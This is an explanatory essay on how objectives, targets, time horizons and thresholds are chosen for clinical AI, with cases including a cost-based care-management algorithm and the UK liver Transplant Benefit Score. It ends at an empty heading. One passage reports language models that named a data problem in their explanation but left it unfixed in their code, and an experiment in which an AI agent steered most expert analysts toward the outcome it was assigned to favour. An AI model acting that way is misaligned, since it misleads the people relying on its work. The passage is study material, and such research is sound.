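# Specifying objectives for clinical AI: what the metrics leave out, how AI errors compare with clinicians', and how missing values are elicited

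## How a clinical decision becomes a number to optimise

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data to predict how an illness will develop, suggest a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. Some systems estimate a single risk, such as the chance that a patient will die within six months, while others rank treatments. Language models, which are trained on text, write answers to medical questions. Engineers build all of these in broadly the same way. They choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, then adjust the software to make it as large or as small as possible. This quantity is the system's *objective*.

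An objective leaves things out, so it may include months of life but not fear, family or the cost of travelling to hospital. An *excluded value* is a consideration that matters to patients, clinicians or the public but has no weight in the objective. Some exclusions are harmless, but others change which treatment ranks highest, and the patient may have no way of knowing that this has happened.

In the 1950s, researchers began to develop medical decision analysis, which separates the probability of each outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be for someone. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a short 14-year-old boy who has no clear hormone deficiency and might take growth hormone. Better studies could show how likely the injections are to add two centimetres, but not whether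 two centimetres are worth two years of daily injections. The boy, his doctor and the insurer may well disagree about that.

### One patient, six choices

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes an imaginary patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to be there for the birth of her granddaughter, who is due in about six months. Her doctor leans towards chemotherapy, but the hospital's algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. The algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years. Each is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for death. The doctor accepts the recommendation because, on average, the algorithm gets better results than doctors do alone.

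To produce such a recommendation, somebody had to choose an outcome, a time horizon, a unit of scoring, a set of weights, a threshold and a test of success.

In a predictive model, the recorded outcome that the software learns to predict is the *target*, or label. It is often also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, and it can differ from what they care about even when the records are perfect. Even death, which hospitals record reliably, can be a misleading proxy. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) recounts a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained models on the records of pneumonia patients to help decide whom to admit to hospital. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Doctors explained that this was probably because they often sent asthmatic patients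 straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The deaths were counted correctly, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and the records could only show who died under the care each patient got. Alice's case could have the same problem. If doctors gave chemotherapy mainly to fitter patients, past survival figures will make it look more effective than it is.

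The horizon, the unit and the weights are easiest to follow with some arithmetic. In *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) asked patients to imagine an average survival of four months with supportive care and seven with chemotherapy. Those figures are old and serve only as an example. Suppose that the risk of death stays constant from month to month. Suppose also that a month has an invented quality weight of 0.7 with supportive care and either 0.35 or 0.45 with chemotherapy.

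| Way of scoring | Comfort care | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted months, chemotherapy weight 0.35 | 2.8 | 2.45 |
| Quality-adjusted months, chemotherapy weight 0.45 | 2.8 | 3.15 |
| The same with weight 0.45, counting only the first three months | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance of being alive at six months | 22% | 42% |

The recommendation flips when the weight passes 0.40, and no scan or blood test can show whether a month of nausea and fatigue is worth 0.35 or 0.45. It flips back if the count stops at three months, because a short horizon keeps the side effects and cuts off most of the extra time. The last row uses the measure Alice herself would pick, and on it chemotherapy nearly doubles her chances, whatever the quality weight. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a paper on software that learns treatment policies, sensibly advises that if small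 changes in the scoring produce a different policy, researchers have found a problem in their specification and should not declare one policy the best.

A *threshold* is the predicted risk above which a system raises an alert or recommends action. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested an algorithm that predicted death within 180 days in cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. The clinics used it to remind clinicians to talk with patients about their priorities. Each week, each clinician saw a list of the patients with the highest predicted risk, limited to six people and excluding anyone below 10%. The cap of six and the 10% threshold are both value judgements. The cap protected clinicians' time, but it also meant they got no reminder that week about a seventh patient above the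 threshold, however ill she was. In a longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 35.2% of high-risk patients died, against 3.4% of the rest. Even so, 622 of the 1,417 deaths were among patients the algorithm had not classed as high risk.

Then someone has to decide what counts as success. In the Pennsylvania trial, documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of encounters with high-risk patients, and the share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Manz and colleagues count this fall as a reduction in low-value care, and for most patients it may be. But suppose Alice takes chemotherapy, holds her granddaughter and dies ten days after her last dose. Her care would count as a failure on this measure. Manz and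 colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not measure mental health, quality of life or distress.

Systems that learn by trial and error are trained to increase a *reward*, the number they receive for an outcome or an answer. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early. A language model's answers can be graded with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria with points. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of software that writes up consultations and leaves out an instruction about chest pain. If the rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, even graders who apply it carefully will not check for the omission.

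### Five ways a value drops out

Values go missing for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

- Nobody recorded it. Alice's medical record has no field for a granddaughter's due date.
- Somebody recorded it, but the builders did not use it. The Pennsylvania trial counted whether a conversation note existed, and took no account of what the patient had said.
- It got a default weight. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by length of life and not by its quality, according to *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), which amounts to a weight of zero for quality.
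- Nobody could state it. A doctor sees that a breathless patient needs a breathing tube and cannot fully explain how she knows.
- It differs between patients. Two people have the same cancer and the same prognosis, but one has settled all his affairs and the other has a daughter about to give birth.

Alice's hope is a *contextual factor*, a circumstance of the patient's life that changes which treatment is right. Caring duties and lack of money are others. Patients can usually describe these factors easily if a clinician asks, though clinicians miss them too. Adding fields to the record helps up to a point, but Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a form long enough to capture everything a patient cares about would make consultations unworkable. They add that the answers would go out of date, because a patient may refuse six more months of suffering and then learn that her daughter is pregnant.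 Silvestri and colleagues likewise note that the wish to reach a child's wedding may outweigh any estimate of survival, and that their own method could not easily account for it.

Their method could measure how much patients differ. They interviewed 81 people who had already had chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer, and asked how much extra life would make the treatment worth its side effects, from one week up to 24 months. With severe side effects, five patients would have accepted it for a single week, while others would have refused it even for 24 months. The median was 9 months for severe side effects and 4.5 for mild ones. These were answers about a hypothetical patient, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they were not random, since no one asked for less extra life when the side effects got worse. An objective that used the median would be wrong for patients at either extreme,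 such as a man who would accept treatment for one week and thought somebody might discover a cure in that time, or a woman who would refuse it even for two years and said she had lived a full life.

The breathing-tube example is harder, because asking may not help. *Tacit knowledge* is what a practitioner knows and uses but cannot fully state. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observes that cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and that some ride well despite holding a mistaken theory of it. He argues that skilled people rely on many small cues while attending to the whole that the cues make up. Turning their attention to the cues spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Recognising a face works in the same way. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble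 a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Polanyi sees diagnosis as a similar skill, since a textbook list of symptoms is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

*Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* applies the idea to patients who are short of oxygen. An experienced doctor at the bedside takes in far more than the same doctor hears when a junior describes the patient over the telephone. A database probably omits whatever is lost in the call. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said that judgement also draws on what patients do not say and how they look when they speak, and was sure that no algorithm would ever process everything involved.

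Polanyi accepted that study can make part of a tacit skill explicit, as when films of skilled movement show some of the acts that make it up. Software that learns from examples can pick up patterns that nobody has listed, which is how computers came to recognise faces. Tacit knowledge causes trouble more specifically when a cue that clinicians rely on does not reach the software as data, or when whoever writes the objective cannot say what a good result is.

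*The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation*, a 2018 paper in favour of decision tools that patients run themselves, argues that tacit knowledge may contribute to a tool only after someone has made it explicit and shown that it improves the result. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, argues that such knowledge can never be made fully explicit, because research evidence, clinical expertise and attention to patients' values all rest on judgement that no one has codified. Thornton seems right that applying written rules takes judgement. The sceptics are right to want a check, since an outsider cannot tell an unexplained hunch from a habit or a prejudice. But a hospital can check a doctor's hunches without asking her to explain them, by recording which patients she thought were in danger and seeing how often she was right.

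### The case for writing the objective down

These problems don't make unwritten judgement safer, because people can inspect a written objective and argue with it. Yu and colleagues give the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black, which the equation's developers had introduced to make the estimate more accurate. In 2020 major hospitals began to object, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to a transplant, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without race. Critics could challenge the adjustment because it was written into the equation. If thousands of doctors had been making it in their heads, critics would have had no written rule to challenge.

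Inspecting an algorithm's objective has limits when its calculation stays hidden. Alice's doctor knows that the algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years, but not whether it recommended against chemotherapy because of severe expected side effects or because she would probably die before the birth anyway. Muralidharan and colleagues note that the difference matters a good deal to her. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* is less concerned, because a doctor who understands what a system aims at can tell the patient, and they can work out together how far that aim applies to her. That would be enough for them to discuss the granddaughter, but it would not tell Alice whether chemotherapy is likely to keep her alive until the birth.

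Explicit models are also consistent. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* observes that simple scoring rules let clinicians apply shared expertise in the same way to every patient. Experts can audit the rules and change them. But a bad weight then harms every patient in the same way.

The strongest reason is that unaided judgement leaves out so much. *Physician Characteristics Strongly Predict Patient Enrollment in Hospice* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2015) examines 198,948 Americans who had died after a diagnosis of cancer with a poor prognosis. It estimates that moving a patient from the tenth of doctors who used hospice care least to the tenth who used it most would raise her chance of receiving it from 58% to 73%, a larger effect than those of age, sex, race or other illnesses. Patients may have sought out like-minded doctors, which would exaggerate the figure. But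 the link weakened only somewhat when the researchers assigned each patient to the first doctor who had treated the cancer, a choice less likely to reflect shared views. The paper also cites earlier research in which patients' own preferences had little to do with whether they received hospice care.

The lung cancer interviews support the same conclusion. All 81 patients had received chemotherapy, with no algorithm involved in the decision, at a time when its likely benefit was about three months of life. Eighteen said they would choose it again for that benefit, while 55 would have chosen it to relieve symptoms even if it did not extend their lives. Only a quarter remembered a doctor mentioning supportive care as an option. Some may have forgotten or been judging with hindsight, but Silvestri and colleagues conclude that some had probably not received the treatment they would have chosen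 if fully informed.

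## Choosing the outcome the system predicts

Someone must choose the outcome a system predicts, called its target, before anyone can debate weights or thresholds, and the choice often depends on what data already exist. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in healthcare and education about how they had chosen targets. Most started from data their organisations already had and worked backwards, rather than defining a concept, designing a way to measure it and then collecting data, as textbooks describe. They wanted the target to be valid, meaning that it measured what they cared about. They also wanted it to be something software could predict well, simple to explain, available at other institutions and obtainable with few resources.

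Participants often compromised on validity to meet their other aims. One used a fixed cut-off to decide whether to go ahead with a project: 0.7 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Validity has no such number, so it is easier to compromise on. Another participant, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease proved hard to predict. The kidney predictions were more accurate, partly because the blood markers used to make them were closely related to the definition of kidney trouble being predicted. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method. In a hospital it would be a serious flaw, and the accuracy score would not reveal it.

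### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

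Spending was a reasonable outcome to predict because sicker people generally need more care, insurers record every dollar, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. By that measure, this algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995.

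The researchers then compared the same scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses did not fully explain the gap. It arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the data had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will give a lower score to people who get less care than they need.

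Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the size of the bias. They replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used hindsight about which illnesses patients turned out to have, so a new target would not necessarily remove all of the bias.

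In a separate test of new targets, they trained three models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest in a part of the data held back for testing.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
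| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so accuracy alone was not enough to choose between them. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, the kind a care programme has the best chance of preventing.

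The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the system's target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments but corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

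In October 2019 New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm. They called the discriminatory results unlawful, whether intended or not, and told the company to stop using the product unless it could show that the product was not discriminatory, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The researchers offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms, according to *Research Insights* from the health research foundation NIHCM.

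The case is now a standard warning. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, retell it for clinicians and advise them to ask how the makers of any tool defined its target. "Sepsis", for example, might mean a billing code, a doctor's note, a formal surveillance definition or a course of treatment, and each would produce a different model. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that predicted spending can properly inform insurance prices but may be the wrong basis for deciding who would benefit from extra care.

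The new target still relies on the assumption, which Obermeyer and colleagues state, that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme. But a patient with five well-controlled conditions might gain less than a patient with two uncontrolled ones.

### Illnesses that nobody has diagnosed

Counting illnesses brings the target closer to need, but medical records list only the illnesses someone has noticed. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured the shortfall using UK Biobank, a research project that tested volunteers' blood whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among people whose blood sugar was in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes or treatment for it. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood.

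The researchers then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. All the models used the same information about each person, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results. When the top-scoring tenth of people got a test, the models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range results, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia.

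The two kinds of model also selected different people for testing. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses caught 32% of the undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood results caught 89%. But the blood-result model selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the diagnosis model, and only about 3% of those selected by either model had a diabetes-range result. Whether testing that many people is a good use of blood tests depends on their cost and on what early treatment achieves, which the study could not estimate.

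Poorer and non-white patients were diagnosed with anaemia earlier than other patients, even after the researchers accounted for its severity. The researchers could not explain why. Anyone correcting a target for under-diagnosis therefore has to measure which groups it affects, because assuming that poorer and non-white patients are always diagnosed late could make things worse.

A single blood result is not a diagnosis either. Among people with anaemia-range results who still had no diagnosis at a repeat assessment some years later, only 26% remained in that range. A doctor may also have had good reason not to act on a borderline result. But borderline cases do not explain the models' poor performance, because the gap between the two anaemia models widened to 48% when Jeong and colleagues counted only people with clearly low haemoglobin.

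### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Sometimes the weak target is an expert's judgement. Yu and colleagues mention a study of knee X-rays in which AI reduced bias because of an unusual choice of target. Radiologists commonly grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the scale may miss something inside the knee.

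Training software to copy the radiologists' grades could not have distinguished between these explanations, because the software would have missed whatever the scale misses. The researchers instead trained a neural network mainly to predict how much pain each patient reported, from the X-ray alone. They trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's scores accounted for 43%.

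The network's only input was the image, so a patient's stressful job or loneliness could affect its score only by leaving some trace in the joint. The new target therefore recovered the part of patients' pain that correlates with visible features of the knee and that the standard grades leave out. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it was not simply detecting race and guessing pain from that. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

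These results describe groups, and the network predicted individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grades, and nobody knows exactly which features it used. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remained unexplained. Still, the choice of outcome could affect treatment. If surgeons judged severity by the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether surgery would help those extra patients.

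### Many images, one patient

A target can measure the right thing at the wrong level. Image software is usually trained on small pieces, such as a patch of tissue or a single suspected parasite, while a doctor has to decide about a whole patient.

Suppose two patients have a parasitic infection, one with 98 parasites in her blood sample and the other with 2. Model A finds all 98 parasites in the first sample and none in the second. Model B finds 60 in the first and one in the second. Neither model raises any false alarms, and the clinic treats anyone in whom the software finds a parasite. Model A finds 98% of the parasites but only one of the two infected patients, while Model B finds 61% of the parasites and both patients. A developer who compares the models by the number of parasites found will choose Model A, because nearly all the parasites are in the first patient's sample.

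Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond validation loss*, met a version of this problem with a device that diagnoses infection with the worm *Loa loa* by filming fresh blood and looking for movement. If the blood clots first, the worms cannot move and the device may miss them, so the team built a program to detect clotted samples from seven still frames per patient. They tuned it once for how well it classified frames and once for how well it classified patients. Tuning for frames gave worse results on patients than tuning for patients did. Across the settings they tried when tuning for frames, performance on frames did not correlate with performance on patients.

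The size of the difference is uncertain because this was one small task and the team seems to have reported results on the same data that guided the tuning, which would inflate scores on whichever measure they were tuning for. But the remedy takes little extra work. Developers can still train a model on frames or patches, and use patient-level results to choose its settings and decide which version to keep.

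### Comparing candidate targets

One objection to changing the target is that it replaces one flawed measure with another, since every target is a proxy. A count of chronic conditions gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one, and people report pain differently. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that even the blood test for diabetes may give higher results in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

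People can compare imperfect targets even though no perfect one exists. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) considers cases where nobody can observe the ideal target. It compares an algorithm's scores with several reasonable proxies and with something the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race or a different outcome. If the scores follow what it should not predict more closely than they follow the reasonable proxies, something is wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues had no direct measure of need either. Their case was convincing because diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure have different weaknesses but all supported the same conclusion.

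The comparison starts with a list of candidate outcomes. For a care programme, these might include total cost, emergency admissions, recorded diagnoses, blood results and patients' own reports of their health. The list should show whether each outcome describes a patient or an image, what period it covers and what care the patient was receiving. The type of care is easy to forget, but patients already in the programme may have stayed well because of the programme. A model trained on their records could wrongly classify them as not needing help, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients. One solution is to train only on patients who had ordinary care, provided that the data capture why some patients got more.

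Developers who let a language model choose the outcome should check its choice. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction software for several settings. In healthcare, when the request did not mention the effect of past care, none of the six older models accounted for it in their code, and the five newer ones did so in 2% of responses. In 40% of responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the researchers specified the target, the assumption behind it and the method, the models followed these instructions 99% to 100% of the time. The person asking may not notice a bad choice. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

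The next step is to train the same kind of model on each candidate and have every version rank the same patients. The important comparison is which patients each version places above the threshold. If two sets of scores each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call close agreement, their top 3% will share only about 60% of their patients. With 1,000 patients and 30 places, roughly 12 of the places would go to different people depending on the target, and somebody should read those patients' notes.

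Each version then needs checking against outcomes it did not learn from, separately for each group of patients. Those outcomes should come from a different source from the training data if possible, because later diagnoses have much the same gaps as earlier ones. Jeong and colleagues found that an anaemia model trained to predict future diagnoses ranked first among their models when judged by later diagnoses but last when judged by haemoglobin. A good measurement can be enough for a check even if it exists for only a few patients. Two data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues trained models on an outcome that was easy to obtain and tested them against a better one that was rarely available.

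The last step is to write down what the chosen target leaves out, in words clinicians can understand. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the note might read: "This score predicts how many long-term conditions will be active next year. It does not account for pain, undiagnosed illness, how severe the conditions are, whether the programme would help, or who looks after the patient at home."

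## Setting the time horizon and the goal of a score: the UK liver transplant scheme

A model that predicts survival needs a time limit, and the choice of limit can determine which patient comes first. This happened with the Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK has used since March 2018 to match many of its donated livers to patients. There are not enough livers for everyone on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, counted 781 people on the list in its report on the years to March 2025.

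The score's designers had to choose a goal, a time horizon and a test of success, as the builders of any clinical AI system do, and the results of their choices are unusually well documented. The score comes from regression models, a much older technique than language models, and some statisticians object to calling it AI.

### Three goals that pick different patients

Before 2018, each donated liver went first to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and doctors there generally gave it to the patient who seemed to need it most. In November 2013 a working group began to compare alternatives. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's brief was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

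The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) explains the three goals the health service considered. Under *need*, the liver goes to the person likely to die soonest without it. Under *utility*, it goes to the person likely to live longest with it. Under *benefit*, it goes to the person whose life it would extend the most. The three imaginary patients below show how the goals can conflict.

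| Patient (invented figures) | Expected days alive without a transplant | Expected days alive with one | Days gained | Chosen under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1,300 | 1,240 | Need |
| B | 200 | 1,600 | 1,400 | Benefit |
| C | 900 | 1,700 | 800 | Utility |

Allocating livers by need is easy to explain, and most countries' schemes do it. Doctors can also predict fairly well who will die without a transplant, but the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most years of life from each liver but leaves sick people waiting. It also relies on predictions of survival after a transplant, which are much less certain. Allocating by benefit is a compromise between the two, but the British Liver Trust describes it as the hardest goal to check.

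*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the scheme's designers compared the goals by simulation. The designers built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then took the records of patients whose data had not been used to build either model and simulated who would have received each liver under the first model alone, the second alone, or the two combined. They judged the results by deaths on the list and years of life, and the combination did best. The working group had recommended transplant benefit as the goal in November 2014.

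Counting survival from registration, rather than from the day of the operation, was sensible. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that the UK judges its national scheme this way. A scheme judged only on survival after surgery could improve its results by choosing the healthiest people on the list, because deaths among those still waiting would not count. But both measures in the brief concerned only death and time alive. Giving weight to pain or exhaustion could not improve a rule's score on either measure, so the simulations could not show any advantage in doing so.

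### Two predictions and a subtraction

When a liver becomes available, the software makes two predictions for each eligible patient:

*score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant*

A patient's expected number of days alive is the sum of their chances of being alive on each day of the five years. For example, a 90% chance of being alive on day 400 adds 0.9 to the total. The maximum score is 1,826, the number of days in five years.

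The chances come from Cox models, a standard method that starts with a survival curve for a reference patient and raises or lowers the risk of death for each characteristic. There are four models, two for patients with liver cancer and two for other patients. Together the models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. Because the donor's details affect the score, the ranking can change with each liver. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if their doctors decline, the offer passes down the list.

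Public explanations often describe the score as the difference between two chances of being alive in five years, which is a different objective from counting days of life. Suppose that, without a transplant, one patient would die next month and another in four years. Neither would live five years, so a score based on the chance of doing so would rate their need as equal. A score that counts days would give the first patient a much greater need.

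The score covers only livers from donors who died after a brain injury, and most but not all of the adults waiting for one. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and patients with "variant syndromes" have separate routes to a transplant. Variant syndromes are conditions, such as unbearable itching, that can justify a transplant without an immediate threat to life. About one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list go to patients with these syndromes, whom the scheme ranks mainly by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, patients picked by the score received 2,389 livers, a little over a third of all transplants from deceased donors, according to figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

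### How a five-year limit favours older patients

The benefit score disadvantaged younger patients, even though they have more years to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, and cite a 2024 analysis that measured the effect. That analysis used the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, all sick enough to join the waiting list, and filled in the score's other inputs with representative synthetic data. The table shows the score's median predictions.

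| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Expected days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference between the two rows above | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. By both measures, the older group gained nearly twice as much.

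The older and younger patients had similarly severe liver disease. Both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the British severity score based on blood tests, and they did not differ on two foreign severity scores either. But at the same severity, the model predicted that older people would die much sooner without a transplant. An older patient with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to be likely to get an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

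The gap between the two groups in the third row is 624 days, of which survival without a transplant accounts for 598 and survival with one for 26. Most people of any age who receive a liver are still alive five years later, so predicted survival with a transplant over that period differs little between patients. As a result, a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need. Narayanan and colleagues point out the irony, since predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be the new scheme's main advantage.

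To see what the limit leaves out, suppose the older patient would live exactly 12 years with a new liver and the younger one exactly 18. Without a transplant, the older patient would live 263 days and the younger one 861, as before.

| Years counted (hypothetical patients) | Older patient gains | Younger patient gains | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | Older |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years | Older |
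| 15 | 11.3 years | 12.6 years | Younger |
| No limit | 11.3 years | 15.6 years | Younger |

The order reverses at about 13.6 years. Doubling the limit to ten years would not help this younger patient, because both people would still be alive then. To credit the younger patient's extra years, a developer would need a horizon long enough to include some of them.

Real patients may not match the example. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who did and did not receive a transplant over a much longer period. The gain in survival was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. Older patients therefore no longer have a large advantage, but the youngest adults do not gain the most, partly because they also survived longest without a transplant.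 These figures also have a cut-off. The two youngest groups both lived a little over 12 years after a transplant, which may mean that many of them were again still alive when the count stopped.

The designers chose five years because they had plenty of data for that period and much less for longer ones. That was reasonable statistically, since a forecast for 2045 would rest on patients who had their operations decades ago. But the choice also had an ethical effect, which a patient group had predicted. In 2015, three years before the launch, the group told the health service that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain, and that long waits could deprive them of careers and families.

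Any time horizon favours some age groups over others. Counting a whole lifetime would almost inevitably favour younger patients, and people disagree about whether that is fair. Some supporters of younger patients also argue that these patients were often born with their disease, while older patients' illness more often results from drinking. Choosing a horizon cannot settle that argument, because it is about who deserves a liver.

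Under the old system, older patients were more likely to die waiting for a transplant. After 2018, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became about equal across ages. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths on the list could reasonably conclude that the scheme was working properly.

That defence depends on accurate waiting-list predictions. The researchers who analysed the Edinburgh patients warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make them less accurate. One possible bias resembles the problem with the asthmatic pneumonia patients. Doctors gave livers to the patients they thought were in most danger, which took those patients off the list before anyone could see how long they would have survived without a transplant.

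### One patient's score

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned of the score by accident, and that her own liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually found a web app that a surgeon and his team had built to calculate the score, and used it to see how much her age counted against her. Her doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeals process.

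A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. The specialist's claim was therefore too strong, but judging whether younger people had a fair chance also requires knowing how many of them were waiting and how ill they were. The BBC reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*.

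### Deaths before and after 2018

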